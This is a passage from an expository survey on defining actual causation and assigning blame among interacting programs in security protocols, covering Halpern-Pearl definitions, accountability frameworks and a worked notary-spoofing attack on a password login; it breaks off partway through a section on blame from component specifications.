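# Actual causation and blame among interacting programs in distributed protocols

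## Message-passing programs, logs and the difference between deviating and causing

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and what brought it about on that occasion. "This worn brake caused this crash" is a claim about actual causation, unlike the general claim that worn brakes cause crashes, which can be true even if the brake had nothing to do with this crash. Philosophers have long argued over how to define the relation, and lawyers need it because liability often depends on it. Computer scientists took it up for much the same reason. When several programs exchange messages and something goes wrong, such as a stranger getting into someone's account, a record of what each program did may well survive, and it may show that several of them did things they should not have done. Someone then has to work out which of those deviations made a difference.

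Since about 2010, a fairly small body of research has tried to answer that question with definitions precise enough to use in proofs. Much of it starts from the account of actual cause that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and revised in 2005. Their account dealt with events, so researchers had to adapt it to programs that run at the same time and react to one another.

### Parties, programs and logs

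A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. It prescribes a program for each party, such as a user or a server, and that program is the party's norm. An honest party runs its norm. A deviant is a party whose program differs from its norm, whether or not the difference causes harm. For example, if the norm is to receive a message, generate a fresh random number and send both back, a party that sends the same number every time is a deviant.

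*Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) describes message-passing programs in a deliberately small language. A program is a list of numbered lines, each of which computes something locally, sends a message, receives one or checks a condition. There are no loops or branches. A program that fails a check stops for good, and a program that reaches a receive line waits there until a message arrives. The programs run concurrently and take turns in no fixed order, so the same programs can produce many different executions. A send line does not specify a recipient, so any party waiting for a message may pick it up. This represents a network on which an attacker can intercept traffic.

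A trace is the sequence of steps in one execution, together with the states they lead to. The log of a trace keeps only the labels of the steps. The label for a local step gives the party and the line number, and the label for a message pairs the line that sent it with the line that received it. For example, ⟨⟨User, 11⟩, ⟨Adversary, 3⟩⟩ records that line 11 of the user's program sent a message that line 3 of the adversary's program received. The label does not include the message's contents, which an investigator has to recover from the programs, so the log is useful only to someone who can examine the code the parties actually ran. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that malicious parties may not make their code available.

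The order of turns is partly accidental, so one step can come before another in a log without affecting it. Leslie Lamport's happens-before relation, from 1978, keeps only the parts of the order where one step could have affected another. Under this relation, one step precedes another if it comes earlier in the same party or if a chain of messages leads from it to the other. Say a user sends a key to two notaries and each looks the key up in its own database. Both lookups precede the user's comparison of the answers, but neither lookup precedes the other, whichever the log lists first.

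It remains to say what "going wrong" means. A security property is a set of acceptable traces, and a violation is a trace outside that set. Most of the definitions concern safety properties, whose every failure shows up in a finite stretch of execution. In symbols, a property *P* is a safety property if

$$\forall t \notin P \;\; \exists\, t' \text{ a finite prefix of } t \;\; \forall t'' : \; t' \cdot t'' \notin P$$

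where *t′ · t″* is the prefix followed by any continuation. "Nobody but the owner ever gets access to the account" is a safety property: once a stranger has got in, no later step can make it true that no stranger ever did. "The owner eventually gets access" is not one, because after any finite wait access might still come at the next step. For someone assigning causes the restriction is convenient, since there is always a moment by which the damage is done and a finite log to search.

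### The notary attack

One attack on a password login is a good test of the definitions. A user wants to log in to a server with a shared password, over a network that an attacker may control. The server sends its public key, and the user encrypts the password with that key so that only the server can read it. The weak point is the first contact, when the user cannot tell whether the key is the server's. Perspectives, a 2008 system, addressed this by having the user consult notaries, independent machines that track which key belongs to whom. In the version that Datta and colleagues built on this idea, the user asks three notaries and accepts the key if at least two confirm it.

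A notary's norm is to receive a key, look up its owner and return a signed statement naming that owner. The user's norm is to request access, receive a key, send it to all three notaries, wait for all three answers, check for a majority and only then send the encrypted password. The server's norm is to answer a request with its public key and wait for an encrypted message containing a user name, a password and the name of the party asking for access. If the hash (a scrambled fingerprint) of the user name and password matches the one it has stored, the server enters that party in its access table. The adversary's norm is the empty program, since ideally it would take no part. The security property is that only the user, who owns the account, ever appears in the table for that account.

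In the attack, all three notaries run a different program, which skips the lookup and declares any key it receives to be the server's. The log has twenty entries, twelve for messages and eight for local steps.

| Entries | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends an access request meant for the server; the adversary intercepts it. |
| 2 | Posing as the server, the adversary sends the user its own public key. |
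| 3–5 | The user sends this key to the first, second and third notary. |
| 6–8 | Each notary returns a signed statement that the key is the server's. |
| 9–10 | The user finds a majority and encrypts its name and password with the adversary's key. |
| 11 | The user sends the result; the adversary receives it. |
| 12 | The adversary decrypts the password. |
| 13–14 | The adversary sends the real server an access request and receives the server's key. |
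| 15–16 | The adversary encrypts the user's name and password, adds its own name as the party asking for access, and sends this to the server. |
| 17–20 | The server decrypts the message, computes the hash, finds that it matches and enters the adversary in the access table. |

The access table is in order until the violation at entry 20, although the adversary has what it needs by entry 12. The adversary and the three notaries deviate from their norms. The user and the server follow theirs, but the attack could not succeed without them. The user hands over the password, and the server's norm accepts a correct password regardless of whose name comes with it.

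In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, the sequel from May of the same year, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) add unrelated activity of the kind found in real logs. Two more users run a small exchange at the same time. One should send a random number to the other but contacts the server first, and the server replies, though its norm includes no such step. Six of the eight parties now deviate from their norms. The extra exchange does not affect the password or the access table, and the adversary would have got in without it.

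### Deviating without causing

The but-for test, the oldest way to separate what mattered from what did not, counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Datta and colleagues trace it to David Hume in the eighteenth century. To apply it to programs, an analyst examines a counterfactual trace, an execution that did not occur, and checks whether the violation is still there. The adversary's conduct counts as a cause under this test because the server would have had no reason to enter the adversary in the table if the adversary had done nothing. The second user's conduct does not, since the adversary would still be in the table if that user had left the server alone.

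Datta and colleagues use the film *Flight* (2012) to show that a deviant need not be a cause. A pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a commercial plane, which goes into a locked dive in mid-flight because the maintenance staff failed to replace a mechanical component. The plane would still have dived with a sober pilot, but not if the component had been replaced before take-off. Both the pilot and the maintenance staff deviated, but only the staff's deviation caused the dive. The distinction matters for punishment, since a pilot might lose their licence for flying drunk but could go to prison for manslaughter for causing a fatal crash. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of autonomous agents, also separates deviation from causation, so that an auditor can hold a party responsible for breaking a rule while finding that it did not cause the outcome.

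The film is an easy case, though, because the pilot's condition and the worn part hardly interact. The notaries are a harder case. If the first notary had answered correctly, the other two would still have vouched for the false key, the user would still have found a majority, and the adversary would still have got in. The same is true of the second and third notaries. By this reasoning, no single notary caused the break-in, although the three together plainly did.

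Suppose instead that the first notary had sent no answer. The user's program waits for all three answers before it counts them, so it would have waited forever and never sent the password. With this replacement, each notary is a cause. Whether the same lie counts as a cause therefore depends on what replaces it, and the but-for test does not specify which replacement is right. The test also counts the user as a cause, because there would have been no break-in without its message at entry 11. Yet the user did nothing wrong, and under the same test the three lying notaries can fail to count as causes. Later definitions handle these difficulties differently, and they do not all give the same answer for the notary attack.

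### Accountability without causes

Working methods for holding parties to account existed well before anyone applied a definition of actual cause to security protocols. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents one for distributed systems in general and tests it on a network file system, a peer-to-peer email system and a system for distributing data to many receivers. Each machine, or node, keeps a log of the messages it has sent and received. Every entry carries a hash that depends on all the entries before it, and the node signs its latest hash whenever it sends a message. If the node later alters an old entry, its log no longer matches the hashes it has signed. Other nodes, acting as witnesses, fetch the log at intervals, feed the recorded inputs to a reference copy of the software the node should be running, and compare the outputs. The software has to be deterministic,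 so any mismatch proves a fault, and the witness can pass the proof on for any other node to check.

The witnesses also pool the signed hashes to catch a node that shows different logs to different partners. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a node with ten units of storage to lend. If it grants eight to one client and five to another before either has returned any, each client sees a proper reply, and only comparing the two replies reveals the fault.

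No correct node is ever exposed, and any departure from the protocol whose effects reach a correct node eventually leads to the exposure or lasting suspicion of a faulty node, though this may be an accomplice rather than the node that began it. Nodes are suspected when they fail to respond, and they can clear themselves by answering, since a slow network can look the same as a refusal. These guarantees require at least one correct node in each group made up of a node and its witnesses. A replay cannot show whether a node reports the outside world truthfully, so a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale would escape detection. A notary that had entered a false key in its own database would presumably escape detection too.

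Suppose the databases are sound and we apply an audit of this kind to the notary attack, setting aside that PeerReview assumes every node already has a key reliably bound to its identity, which is what the notaries are there to establish. The witnesses would expose the three notaries, because the reference software would have named the key's true owner, and the adversary, for sending any messages at all. In the cluttered version, they would also expose the server and the second user, without distinguishing them from the others. The audit would list the deviants accurately, but as Datta and colleagues point out, PeerReview detects local faults, in which a node sends a message it should not have sent or ignores one it should have answered. It does not determine whether the system as a whole has violated some property, or who caused the violation.

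That may not matter much to the operator of a file system, since a faulty node needs repair whether or not it has done damage yet. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, argue that the approach does not work for security protocols, because nobody can monitor all the communication. A web server, for example, cannot know whether two of its clients are talking to each other privately. Blaming every deviation would require checking each party's behaviour in full. A voter in an electronic election would have to refrain from all communication between casting a vote and the final count, even though most of that communication is harmless.

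Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010) designed the framework in *Accountability* for security protocols and tied blame to the protocol's goals. A procedure called the judge examines a run and issues a verdict. The protocol's designer supplies rules stating that if a run has a certain property, the judge may blame certain parties. The judge must be fair, meaning it never blames parties that followed the protocol, and complete, meaning it reaches a verdict whenever the rules require one.

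Verdicts can express partial knowledge. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, a later framework in the same tradition, write them as logical formulas, so that

$$\mathrm{dis}(A_1) \wedge (\mathrm{dis}(A_2) \vee \mathrm{dis}(A_3))$$

means that party *A*₁ was dishonest and so was at least one of *A*₂ and *A*₃. The strongest grade, individual accountability, requires a verdict that singles out at least one particular party. A weaker verdict only identifies a group with a culprit somewhere in it. The method proved useful in practice. Kuesters and colleagues applied it to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, found weaknesses that they had not expected, and showed that one of the protocols was unusable as it stood, for which they proposed a repair.

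The difficulty is deciding what the rules should be. For the notary protocol, a designer could write a rule that blames every notary that signed a false statement if a stranger enters the account. Another designer could write a rule that blames those notaries only if at least two of them signed one. If a single notary lies and the stranger gets in by guessing the password, the first rule blames that notary and the second does not. Both rules are fair in the sense above, because neither ever blames an honest party. To prefer the second, the designer must already have worked out that one false statement cannot produce a majority, which means answering the causal question before writing the rule. Datta and colleagues make this objection. They say that the framework takes the rules as given and complete, and that it lacks a formal definition of a minimal verdict, one that leaves out parties whose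 deviations were irrelevant. Künnemann and colleagues add that when several parties misbehave jointly, a set of rules either misses some of the guilty, treats someone unfairly, or ends up containing the whole method of assigning blame.

Similar notation can describe either who deviated or what caused a violation. In the framework of Graf and colleagues, the formula "notaries 1 and 2, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3" is a statement about who was dishonest. For the notary attack, it is true but weaker than necessary, since all three were dishonest. Künnemann and colleagues use a formula of the same shape to state that all three deviated and that any two of the deviations would have been enough, which explains how the attack worked, as the first reading does not.

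Datta and colleagues conclude that no method can justify blame from the log alone. A small change to the example supports this. If the user's norm required all three notaries to agree and everything else stayed the same, the notaries would still lie, the check at entry 9 would still succeed, and the log would be identical. But a single truthful notary would have stopped the attack, whereas under the majority rule it would have taken two.

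## Halpern and Pearl's definitions of actual cause, 2001 to 2015

The notaries' log looks the same under a majority rule and a unanimity rule because it does not record how the user's decision depends on their answers. Halpern and Pearl first write such dependencies as equations, then define causes relative to those equations. In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), they concede that this may look circular, since the equations already contain causal knowledge. They reply that this knowledge is general (lit matches can start forest fires), while the definition identifies what caused a particular fire.

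### Equations and interventions

A causal model *M* describes a situation with variables, each of which has a range of possible values. Exogenous variables represent the background, and a context, $\vec u$, is one setting of them. Every other variable is endogenous and has a structural equation, which fixes its value given the values of the others. If either lightning (*L*) or a dropped match (*MD*) is enough to burn down a forest, the equation for the forest fire is

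$$FF = L \vee MD$$

The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language. Changing *L* or *MD* can change *FF*, but if a volcano sets the forest alight, *L* and *MD* do not change. The models here are acyclic, meaning the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. A context therefore determines the value of every variable.

An intervention sets a variable by force. It replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone, and the analyst then works out the new values. The notation

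$$(M,\vec u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\varphi$$

means that the statement φ is true in this model and context after an intervention that sets *X* to *x′*. In these terms, *X* = *x* passes the but-for test for φ if both are actually true and some other value *x′* makes φ false.

### Two stone throwers

The standard counterexample to the but-for test comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. Philosophers call this preemption. Suzy's throw plainly caused the shattering, yet it fails the but-for test.

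Let *ST* and *BT* be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, *SH* and *BH* be 1 if their stones hit the intact bottle, and *BS* be 1 if it shatters. The equations are

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

In the actual context every variable is 1 except *BH*. If we set *ST* to 0, *SH* becomes 0, Billy's stone hits, and *BS* is still 1.

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to run the but-for test under a contingency, which is a further intervention on other variables. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Suzy. But the same test makes Billy a cause, since the shattering would have depended on him if Suzy had not thrown. Most of the definition therefore concerns which contingencies to allow. *Causes and Explanations*, in its 2005 journal version, calls $\vec X = \vec x$ (one or more variables with their actual values) an actual cause of φ if three conditions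 hold.

- **AC1.** $(M,\vec u) \models (\vec X = \vec x) \wedge \varphi$
- **AC2.** The endogenous variables divide into two sets $\vec Z$ and $\vec W$, with $\vec X \subseteq \vec Z$, and there are values $\vec x'$ and $\vec w$ such that
  - (a) $(M,\vec u) \models [\vec W \leftarrow \vec w,\ \vec X \leftarrow \vec x']\,\neg\varphi$
  - (b) $(M,\vec u) \models [\vec W' \leftarrow \vec w,\ \vec X \leftarrow \vec x,\ \vec Z' \leftarrow \vec z^{*}]\,\varphi$ for every $\vec W' \subseteq \vec W$ and every $\vec Z' \subseteq \vec Z$, where $\vec z^{*}$ are the actual values of $\vec Z$
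- **AC3.** No proper subset of $\vec X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under the contingency $\vec W = \vec w$. AC2(b) limits which contingencies are allowed. As long as the candidate cause keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the whole contingency or any part of it, even if we reset any of the variables in $\vec Z$ to their actual values. AC3 excludes causes with irrelevant parts. Without it, if dropping a match is a cause of a fire, so is dropping a match and sneezing.

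Suzy's throw is a cause under the contingency that Billy does not throw. If she does not throw either, the bottle survives, so (a) holds. If she does, her stone hits and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we restore to their actual values, so (b) holds. Billy's throw is not a cause under the contingency that Suzy does not throw. Condition (a) holds again, but (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when *BH* is restored to its actual value of 0, since Billy's stone did not actually hit. The bottle then survives because neither stone hits it, so (b) fails. No other contingency makes his throw a cause either.

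The 2001 version differs from the 2005 version only in AC2(b), which has to hold for the contingency as a whole but not for its parts. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the flaw in 2003 with an example in which a prisoner dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and shoots his own. In the example, *A* loads *B*'s gun, *B* does not shoot, and *C* kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, *A*'s loading is a cause because the death would depend on it if *B* had shot and *C* had not. Under the 2005 version, AC2(b) must also hold when only part of that contingency is applied, so that *C* does not shoot and *B* behaves as he actually did. The prisoner then survives even though *A* loaded the gun, so AC2(b) fails.

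### The 2015 version

Further counterexamples followed. In one of them, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The two losing votes are not causes of A's victory under the 2005 version, but they become causes once we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes. If eight of A's supporters had switched to the newcomer, a further switch by one of B's voters would have produced a tie. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, dealt with such cases by forbidding invented contingencies altogether. AC1 and AC3 stay, and a single condition replaces both parts of AC2:

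$$\textbf{AC2(a}^{m}\textbf{).}\quad (M,\vec u) \models [\vec W \leftarrow \vec w^{*},\ \vec X \leftarrow \vec x']\,\neg\varphi$$

for some set $\vec W$ of other variables and some values $\vec x'$, where $\vec w^{*}$ are the *actual* values of $\vec W$. In words, the analyst may freeze other variables as they were but may not change them. Condition (b) is no longer needed, since freezing things as they were cannot by itself undo the outcome.

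With *BH* frozen at 0, neither stone hits if Suzy does not throw, so the bottle survives and her throw is a cause. If Billy does not throw, Suzy's stone still hits, whichever variables are frozen, so his throw is not a cause. These verdicts match those of the 2005 version, but the argument about Billy is much shorter.

Halpern also shows that each part of a cause under the 2015 version is itself a cause under both earlier versions, and that all three agree on but-for causes. They can disagree when several events would each have been enough to produce the outcome. If lightning and a dropped match both set fire to a forest, and either alone would have burned it down, each is a cause under the 2005 version, but only the two together are a cause under the 2015 version.

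Halpern does not claim to have found the correct definition and says that he knows of no convincing way to argue for one. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, object to revising definitions to fit intuitions about a handful of stories. They would start from formal requirements and expect more revisions otherwise. The 2015 version does have some independent support. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, built a family of twelve definitions by a different method, and one of them turned out to be equivalent to the 2015 version.

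### The notaries' vote as equations

Let *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ be 1 if the corresponding notary vouches for the false key and 0 if it names the true owner. Let *K* be 1 if the user accepts the key and *B* be 1 if the adversary breaks in. The context fixes the programs of the user, the adversary and the server, so that

$$K = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N_1 + N_2 + N_3 \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad B = K$$

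In the attack all five variables are 1. The table sets out the tests for the first notary, and for the first two together.

| Test | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*₃ | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| But-for test of the first notary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005, AC2(a): both change, with *N*₂ = 0 as the contingency | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2005, AC2(b): the first lies, contingency in force | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
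| 2005, AC2(b): the first lies, contingency dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015: first notary changes, any others frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2015: first and second notaries change, nothing frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the 2005 version, the first notary's lie is a cause by itself. AC1 holds because the lie and the break-in both happened. AC2(a) holds because the break-in depends on the first notary once the second tells the truth. AC2(b) also requires *B* to stay at 1 when we restore any of *N*₃, *K* and *B* to their actual values. It does, because those values are all 1 and can only help the majority. AC3 holds because a single lie contains no smaller candidate cause. By symmetry, each of the three lies is a cause, so AC3 rules out every pair.

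Under the 2015 version, the first notary alone is not a cause. Freezing the other two notaries leaves two lies in place, and freezing *K* leaves the key accepted. But if the first and second notaries both tell the truth, only one lie remains and the user rejects the key. This pair satisfies AC3 because neither notary is a cause alone. The causes are therefore the three pairs, and the set of all three notaries is not a cause because it is not minimal.

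If the user instead requires unanimity, each lie is a but-for cause, and so a cause under both the 2005 and 2015 definitions. The 2005 verdict is therefore the same under both rules, although the lies mattered in different ways. The 2015 verdict changes from pairs of notaries to single notaries.

The 2015 version tests what would have to change to prevent the outcome. Under majority rule, each pair of lies would also have been enough for the attack, but this need not be true under other rules. If the user had accepted the key on a single confirmation, one lie would have been enough, yet the only cause involving the notaries' lies would be all three together, because all three would have to change. An investigator who wants to know which deviations sufficed needs a different definition.

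### Normality

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that equations alone cannot settle what counts as a cause. An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, so its equation has the same form as the one for a fire that either lightning or a match can start. Most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire but not the antidote a cause of the survival. A definition that used only the equations would have to treat the two alike.

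The solution was to rank worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) uses $s \succeq s'$ to mean that $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$, and some pairs of worlds may have no ranking. AC2(a) then holds only if its witness, the world in which the outcome fails to occur, is at least as normal as the actual world. In the bodyguard example, the witness contains poison and no antidote. The poison makes it less normal than the actual world and the missing antidote makes it more normal, so the two worlds have no ranking and the antidote is not a cause. The ranking also helps with omissions. If a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats a patient, only the doctor assigned to the case counts as a cause, because the other 99 would not normally have stepped in.

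*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), by contrast, grades causes by how normal their most normal witness is, to match people's readiness to call some things causes and not others.

Halpern admits that a modeller can remove any unwelcome cause by ranking its witnesses low enough. He points to outside standards for the ranking, including statistical frequency, moral judgement and convention. A seat belt below the legal standard can be a cause of a death, but not one that met the standard and broke under extreme force. In a protocol, the norms are the natural candidate for such a standard. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, accept that the ranking makes actual causation partly subjective and regard the equations as its objective core.

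Adding normality to the 2015 version can cause problems. The only witness for Suzy's throw is a world in which she does not throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws at an intact bottle and misses. If the modeller ranks that world as less normal than the actual one, her throw is no longer a cause by itself. The two throws instead become a joint cause, provided that a world in which neither child throws is normal enough. The 2005 version avoids this because it can use the world in which neither child throws as the witness for Suzy's throw.

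### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A voter in an 11–0 election and a voter in a 6–5 election can both be causes of the result, but the second seems to have mattered more. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture the difference by counting. If *X* = *x* is a cause of φ, its degree of responsibility is

$$\mathrm{dr} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before φ depends on *X*. The degree is 0 if *X* = *x* is not a cause. In the 11–0 election five other people must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 election each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

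For the first notary, *k* is 1, because one other notary must tell the truth before the break-in depends on whether the first one lies. Its degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2, and the same holds for each of the others. If only two notaries had lied, each of those two would have had degree 1. If unanimity were required, all three lying notaries would also have degree 1.

The three notaries' degrees of 1/2 add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. Degrees also fall as accomplices join. If five notaries all lied and a majority of three were required, each would have degree 1/3. The degree may describe how decisive each lie was, but it would be a poor scale for punishment, because a notary could reduce its degree by recruiting others. Halpern calls the formula naive and considers alternatives, such as weighting the variables or letting the degree shrink exponentially as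 *k* grows.

Blame takes account of what a party believed before it acted. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the party considered possible:

$$\mathrm{db} = \sum_{(M,\vec u)} \mathrm{dr}\big((M_{X \leftarrow x},\vec u),\, X = x,\, \varphi\big)\cdot \Pr(M,\vec u)$$

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Exactly one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

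Suppose the first notary thought that each of the other two would lie with probability 1/2, independently. With probability 1/4 both lie and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. With probability 1/2 exactly one lies and the degree is 1. With probability 1/4 neither lies, no break-in occurs, and the degree is 0. Its degree of blame is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 = \tfrac58$$

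If the program had been certain that the others were honest, its blame would have been 0, even though it lied and its responsibility is still 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may prefer to use the beliefs a party *should* have had, for example when a doctor never checked whether a drug was safe for people with high blood pressure. Their definitions deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, so they do not determine moral blame.

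### When the causes are programs

The equations for the vote leave out most of the real program they came from. They let each notary lie or tell the truth but not stay silent, although silence would have blocked the user's program. The model can include silence if each *N*ᵢ gets a third value, "no answer", and *K* equals 1 only when all three notaries answer and at least two lie. Each lie is then a but-for cause, because replacing it with silence would change *K*. Under the 2015 version, each lie is therefore a cause by itself rather than part of a pair, and the degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. Worse, if the third notary had told the truth while the other two lied, its truthful answer would also be a but-for cause of the break-in.

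A more careful model has one variable for whether a notary answers and another for what it signs. Each act of answering is then a cause by itself, while the lies are causes only in pairs under the 2015 definition. This seems the best description of what happened, but the modeller has to realise beforehand that the distinction matters.

The user's majority check raises a similar difficulty. A programmer could write it as a count or as a list of four cases: all three confirm, only the first and second do, only the first and third, or only the second and third. The program would behave identically for every set of answers. But if the model includes a variable for each case, the first notary alone is a cause under the 2015 version. In the attack, all three notaries confirm, so the first case is true and the rest are false. If "only the second and third confirm" is held false and the first notary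 tells the truth, no case is true and the user rejects the key.

| How the model represents the three lying notaries | Causes, 2005 | Causes, 2015 | Responsibility of one notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer is true or false | each notary | each pair | 1/2 |
| Each answer is true, false or missing | each notary | each notary | 1 |
| Separate variables for answering and for what is signed | each act of answering, each lie | each act of answering, each pair of lies | 1 for answering, 1/2 for lying |
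| True or false, with a variable for each possible majority | each notary | each notary | 1 |

Halpern defends an equivalent change to the forest-fire model. He argues that if the model has variables for how the fire came about, we evidently care about how it came about, and the lightning did help to produce the fire that actually occurred. Gössler and colleagues regard it as one of the approach's most serious faults that a verdict can depend on which of two logically equivalent descriptions the modeller chose. Halpern has a point, because the extra variables permit interventions that the simpler model cannot express. His argument is less persuasive for code, where the choice between a count and a list of cases may reflect only a programmer's habits.

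The order of messages also needs variables of its own. Suppose the user's program stopped listening after two matching answers, and the notaries' lies arrived in numerical order. The third lie would then resemble Billy's stone. The original equations treat the notaries symmetrically and cannot show this. If *C*ᵢ is 1 when the user counts the *i*th notary's lie, the new equations are

$$C_1 = N_1, \qquad C_2 = N_2, \qquad C_3 = N_3 \wedge \neg(C_1 \wedge C_2)$$

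and the user accepts the key if at least two of the *C*ᵢ are 1. Freeze *C*₃ at its actual value of 0, and either of the first two notaries could have stopped the attack by telling the truth. Each is a cause by itself, and the third is not even part of one. The 2005 version gives the same answer.

Scheduling is harder to encode. Equations have a single solution in each context, whereas concurrent programs can run in many orders from the same starting point. The modeller can put the scheduler's choices into the context, but a log records only the choices the scheduler actually made. In the attack, the adversary intercepts the user's first message. If we remove the adversary, the modeller has to specify who receives that message instead, and in the cluttered version of the attack several parties may be waiting for one. The log doesn't show who would have received it, so the modeller must either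 invent a rule for the scheduler or decide whether the break-in has to disappear under every possible schedule or only some.

Defenders of the framework reply that all of this can go into further variables. Halpern and Pearl point out that timestamps can turn a story with feedback into an acyclic model. They also rebuild the stone-throwing example without variables for whose stone hit. Let *T*ᵢ mean that someone's throw reaches the bottle's position at time *i*, *H*ᵢ that the bottle is hit then, and *BS*ᵢ that it has shattered by then. The same two equations hold at every moment:

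$$H_i = T_i \wedge \neg BS_{i-1}, \qquad BS_i = BS_{i-1} \vee H_i$$

Suzy's throw is still a cause and Billy's is not, which answers the complaint that the hit variables had built the verdict into the model. In *Causality & Control Flow*, Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2019) go further and include control flow, the path a program takes through its code, in the equations. They find that this serves much of the purpose of contingencies and allows a simpler definition, and they report convincing results on 34 examples from the literature.

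For a small language without loops, the reply is correct in principle, but the models grow quickly. The notary attack involves twelve send lines and twelve receive lines. Because a send line does not fix its recipient, 110 pairs of a send line and a receive line from different parties are possible, and the log records twelve of them. Causes are also harder to find in a larger model. Even under the 2015 version, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. A proposed contingency is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case. Deciding this under the earlier versions is harder still. Gössler and colleagues raise the further problem that, in programs with loops, a counterfactual execution may have no fixed length.

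Some interventions also have no counterpart in any execution of the programs. For example, an analyst can hold a received message at its actual value while preventing the notary that sent it from sending anything, so the answer has no sender. The comparable contingency in the bottle story is possible, since it requires only an unlucky throw.

The remaining drawback is the freedom to choose the model. Halpern and Pearl consider it a "feature" that people who disagree about a cause must argue over which model is better, as lawyers already do. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) offers some principles for choosing variables and defaults and concludes that applications will need far more. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) still describes building a good model as more an art than a science. Lawyers can argue over a model of one accident, but an auditor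 who wants to process logs automatically needs the model to come from the system. Programs already specify how each step depends on earlier ones. Gössler and colleagues warn that if someone writes separate equations by hand, it is difficult to ensure that the model matches the system that produced the log.

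## Blame from recorded traces and component specifications, since 2010

*Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet, 2010) proposed a way to establish liability when an investigator has no equations for a system and no access to its code, but knows what each part was supposed to do. The paper treats the system as a set of black-box components, each with a specification, and starts from a recorded trace of what each component did. A component corresponds to a party and its specification to a norm, except that a specification may allow many different behaviours.

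Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013) describe medical devices as a typical case in *Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis*. When a system failure harms a patient, an American hospital must report it to the Food and Drug Administration, and an investigator then has to find the cause. The devices may come from several suppliers, and nobody fully understands how they interact. Running the system again could harm another patient, so the investigator has to reason from a single recording of the failure.

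### Cutting off the faulty part of a trace

Let $tr_i$ be the recorded trace of component *i*, $S_i$ the set of traces that its specification allows, and *P* the set of system traces that satisfy the safety property. The approach assumes that the design is sound:

$$S_1 \parallel \cdots \parallel S_n \subseteq P$$

In words, if every component meets its specification, the system cannot fail. A failure therefore implies that at least one component is faulty.

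The analyst first compares each component's trace with its specification, lists the faulty components, *F*, and picks a set of suspects, *I*, from this list. For each suspect, the analyst keeps the longest initial stretch of its trace that the specification allows and replaces the rest with specified behaviour. If the failure disappears from every resulting system trace, *I* is a necessary cause. To test for sufficiency, the analyst keeps the faults in *I* and corrects all the others. If the failure persists, *I* is a sufficient cause.

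To apply this to the notaries' vote, we treat the user and the three notaries as the whole system. The failure is that the user sends its password encrypted with a key that is not the server's. As before, correcting one notary does not prevent the failure but correcting any two does, so each pair is a necessary cause and no single notary is. Each pair is also a sufficient cause, since two lies make a majority.

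The two kinds of cause differ once the user's rule changes. If *n* notaries lie and the user requires *q* confirmations, *q* lies are enough to cause the failure, but preventing it requires correcting *n* − *q* + 1 of the notaries.

| Confirmations required from three lying notaries | Smallest sufficient causes | Smallest necessary causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each notary | all three together |
| 2 | each pair | each pair |
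| 3 | all three together | each notary |

The right-hand column matches the verdicts of Halpern's 2015 definition. The middle column shows which lies would have been enough, information that definition left out.

### The ventilator that broke the laser

These results depend on letting the user react to the corrected answers. Wang and colleagues interpret the 2010 rules as forbidding this, because the rules require every non-faulty component to keep its recorded inputs and outputs. They constructed a counterexample to show the problem with this requirement.

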